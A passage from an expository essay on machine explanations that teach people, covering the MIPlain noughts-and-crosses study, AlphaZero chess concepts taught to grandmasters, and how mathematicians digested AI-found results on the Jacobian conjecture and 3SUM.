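ID3's chess trees, which had baffled experts, arguably met the strong criterion without teaching those experts anything. The ultra-strong criterion asks for an educational explanation and gives a way to measure it:

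effect = (accuracy after studying the examples and the machine's explanation) − (accuracy after studying the examples alone)

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published the first demonstration in 2018. Their participants could not work out a rule about relationships from examples, but could apply it after reading the version a program had learned.

### When the explanation made people worse

The effect can also be negative. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a game about capturing territory on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. The game is noughts and crosses in an unfamiliar form. The researchers had first used the ordinary game and found no consistent effect, partly because most adults already played it well.

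A program called MIPlain learned to win at noughts and crosses and expressed its strategy as logical rules. In these rules, a "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, the player should create two pairs and leave the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one. To win in three, the player should create a single pair, which the opponent must block, to reach a position where the two-move rule applies.

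Participants recruited online were tested on choosing moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and were then tested on 15 again. Everyone saw the correct answers during training, and some also saw explanations of MIPlain's rules in words and pictures. The main comparison covered 58 people with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group.

| Positions | What the explanation offered | Effect on players |
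|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | "Make the winning move" | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | A shortcut, counting pairs | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | A long rule with the two-move rule inside it | Worse (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". They assume that people learn a rule by searching among possible rules, and that the search becomes too large as the rule gets longer. If a rule has *n* clauses, built from *m* templates and *p* basic terms with up to *j* conditions per clause, the number of possible rules is

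*mⁿ* × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

In this game *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. Two clauses allow about a thousand rules, four about a million, and the seven clauses of the three-move rule about 34 billion. From participants' written descriptions, the researchers estimated that the online group could manage two clauses and a group of university students four. People who encountered the three-move rule probably learned only part of it, and someone who remembered "make one pair" but forgot the rest would confidently make the wrong pair.

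The window's other limit is that using a rule must take less effort than solving the problem without it. The one-move rule fails this test because people already look for a winning move.

The account is plausible, but it needs a separate test because the researchers estimated the limits from the same experiment it explains. The student comparison was also tiny, with only two people in the group without explanations. The advice to teach a long strategy as a series of smaller goals is still sensible. Shapiro had found the same remedy for ID3's trees, with expert players supplying the smaller goals.

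### Chess ideas from a program that taught itself

MIPlain taught people a game whose best strategy was already well known. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess program, was a better candidate for teaching people something new. It learned by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that grandmasters did not have.

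AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search through possible continuations. The method uses both:

1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagree about the best move.
2. Take the line of play that the search prefers and several inferior lines, and record the network's activations at each step.
3. Look for a direction in those activations along which the preferred line scores higher than the others. In symbols, find a vector *v* for which *v* · *z*⁺ is greater than *v* · *z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from an inferior one. The method favours vectors that use few of the network's numbers. Each such vector is a candidate concept.
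4. Check that the concept is teachable. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. Train it on some of those positions, test it on the rest, and compare the gain with that from training on random positions.
5. Check that the concept is new. Try to rebuild its vector from patterns in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in the same number of positions from human games. Keep it only if AlphaZero's games consistently give the closer match.

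TCAV, which Been Kim also helped to develop, needed a user to supply the concept. Here the candidate concepts come from the program's own preferences. The teachability check removed 97.6% of them, and the novelty check removed 27.1% of the remainder, which would leave fewer than 20 out of 1,000.

The novelty check is indirect. It tests only whether a pattern is missing from human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a player may know an idea without having had occasion to use it. Some broader evidence suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something extra. At one late layer, activations from its positions spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human positions, although the two sets of positions were about equally varied to begin with.

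The researchers then turned the surviving concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. The players tried some positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and were tested again. In one position, most players would continue attacking on the king's side by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board.

All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson. This is encouraging, but if each had been as likely to get worse as to improve, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. The study compared the student networks' results with those from training on random positions, but it had no second group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions for the same time. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is probably a good guide to strong play but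 does not show whether the players won more games.

Nobody had translated the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues thought that some of AlphaZero's knowledge might require new language, so they relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. The players' comments suggested that they understood the plans. AlphaZero had often combined familiar ideas in ways that went against the usual principles of chess. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero has no such habits. If so, grandmasters may need a reason to try a familiar idea where it does not seem to fit more than they need a new concept.

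### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

In mathematics, a model can write its result in notation that experts already read. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable had helped find. By the end of the day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

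The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is a constant other than zero, points close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture held that points far apart then never do either, and that another map of the same kind reverses the first. The counterexample sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three values:

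(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this. For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

The check does not explain why such a map exists. The determinant could have had more than 1,300 nonconstant terms. All of them cancel, even though a map of this degree has only a few hundred coefficients to adjust. The mathematician Terence Tao called it a "massive miracle" when presented this way. The next day he posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. Others had already explained the example geometrically, but Tao wanted an explanation with fewer miracles and little algebraic geometry.

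His explanation starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, such as (*t* − 1) by (*t* − 2)(*t* − 3). Three different pairs give this same product, so we can't tell from it alone whether the linear factor was (*t* − 1), (*t* − 2) or (*t* − 3). But if we know that the linear factor's root was close to 1, we can still tell which factor is which after a small change to the product, because one root stays close to 1. We can therefore reverse multiplication locally but not globally, which is the required combination of properties.

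The map still has the wrong number of dimensions, since the two factors have five coefficients in total and the product has four. Tao adds two conditions, which leave three dimensions on each side. The permitted pairs of factors form a complicated-looking surface, but surprisingly, a polynomial change of variables turns it into ordinary three-dimensional space. Working this out in coordinates gives essentially the model's formulas. Tao can verify the change of variables but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

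In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the formulas. They left the coefficients as an open problem.

### What the experts added to a model's proof

In September 2026 Anthropic gave two computer scientists a much longer argument to work through. An employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead produced a new algorithm in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams rewrote and extended it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026).

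The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps, and many researchers had assumed that no algorithm could lower the exponent. The new algorithm takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. A related algorithm finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network in about *n*^2.9995 steps instead of *n*³. For a list of a million numbers, the smaller 3SUM exponent alone would save about 1% of the steps, and the algorithm's other overhead is enormous. The discovery matters mainly because computer scientists had used the assumed limits to argue that many other problems were hard.

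The model's algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers, but computes only the entries of the result that are wanted. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, isolate the algebra behind this. Suppose an entry is *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂, which normally takes two multiplications. Set *p*₃ = 0 and *q*₃ = −*q*₁ − *q*₂. Then, for any *x* and *y* values,

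*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ = Σ [(*x*₁ + *pⱼ*)(*yⱼ* + *qⱼ*) + (*x*₂ − *pⱼ*)*yⱼ*] − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃)

where the sum runs over *j* = 1, 2, 3. This takes seven multiplications, which looks like a bad bargain. But a suitable choice of the *x* and *y* values lets many entries share the six products in the sum. If each shared product serves 81 entries, the average cost is 1 + 6/81, or about 1.07 multiplications per entry. The harder part of the proof shows that enough sharing survives when only a scattering of entries is wanted.

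Alman and Vassilevska Williams made several changes to what they had received:

- They replaced a step that the model had invented with results already in the literature.
- They removed the need for random choices.
- They added a version that answers requests for entries one at a time, and used it to refute three more conjectures.
- They worked out which other problems now have faster algorithms and which do not. Nobody yet knows, for example, whether the idea speeds up the search for three points on a line.
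- They avoided the field's usual technical language so that nonexperts could follow the main argument.

They had earlier tried similar approaches with a different algebraic identity and failed. In their paper, they could therefore explain to specialists why this identity works where the more obvious one had not, which the proof alone could not show.

AI also helped with the digestion. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude for writing, figures and checking, and Tao discussed his problem with a chatbot. Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications, then refined the proof with ChatGPT and Codex. They accepted weaker exponents to get a simpler argument.

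The same work is now beginning on many other results. In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. These will take a while to process, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, has a faster algorithm than researchers had thought possible. The blog's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommends a follow-up paper by Ryan O'Donnell to readers who want to understand the result, because he aimed for simplicity over the best bounds. The archive page for Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

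### Translation, teaching or both

Every symbol in these proofs has an agreed meaning, and a specialist can check any line, so they do not need the kind of translation that activations do. A proof assistant can confirm each step, so people can trust the proofs without an explanation. Of the purposes MYCIN's builders gave for explanation, the main ones left for a formally checked proof are understanding and education.

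Most of the remaining work is therefore teaching, but some of it is close to translation. Tao restated an opaque formula as a fact about multiplying polynomials, which his readers already understood. Naming the parts helped, as it had with ID3's chess trees. Tao's account explains the counterexample but not how Claude found it, so it is not a translation of what the model computed. That omission would be serious in an explanation of why a bank refused a loan, but a theorem's truth doesn't depend on how anyone found it.

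It is harder to say whether the teaching has worked. Nobody has tested mathematicians before and after they read these papers, as Michie's strongest criterion would require. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a person who can refute a machine's explanation must have found it intelligible, but this sign of understanding isn't available for a correct proof, which can't be refuted. Mathematicians can instead show that they have understood an idea by using it somewhere new, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did when they refuted the three further conjectures. Because they had Claude's help, this is weaker evidence than an exam would provide, but it is more than most studies of explanation have offered.

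Clancey had designed GUIDON to carry knowledge from experts, through MYCIN, to students. In 2026 the knowledge came from a model, and experts had to learn it before they could teach anyone else. The model had built on people's work, including an algebraic identity from 1981 and a multiplication method from 1982.

The two routes also leave out different things. MYCIN's rules did not include the reasons behind them, but somebody usually knew those reasons or could look them up. A proof contains its full justification but may still not give a reason that a person can grasp and remember, as Tao found with the last step of the counterexample.
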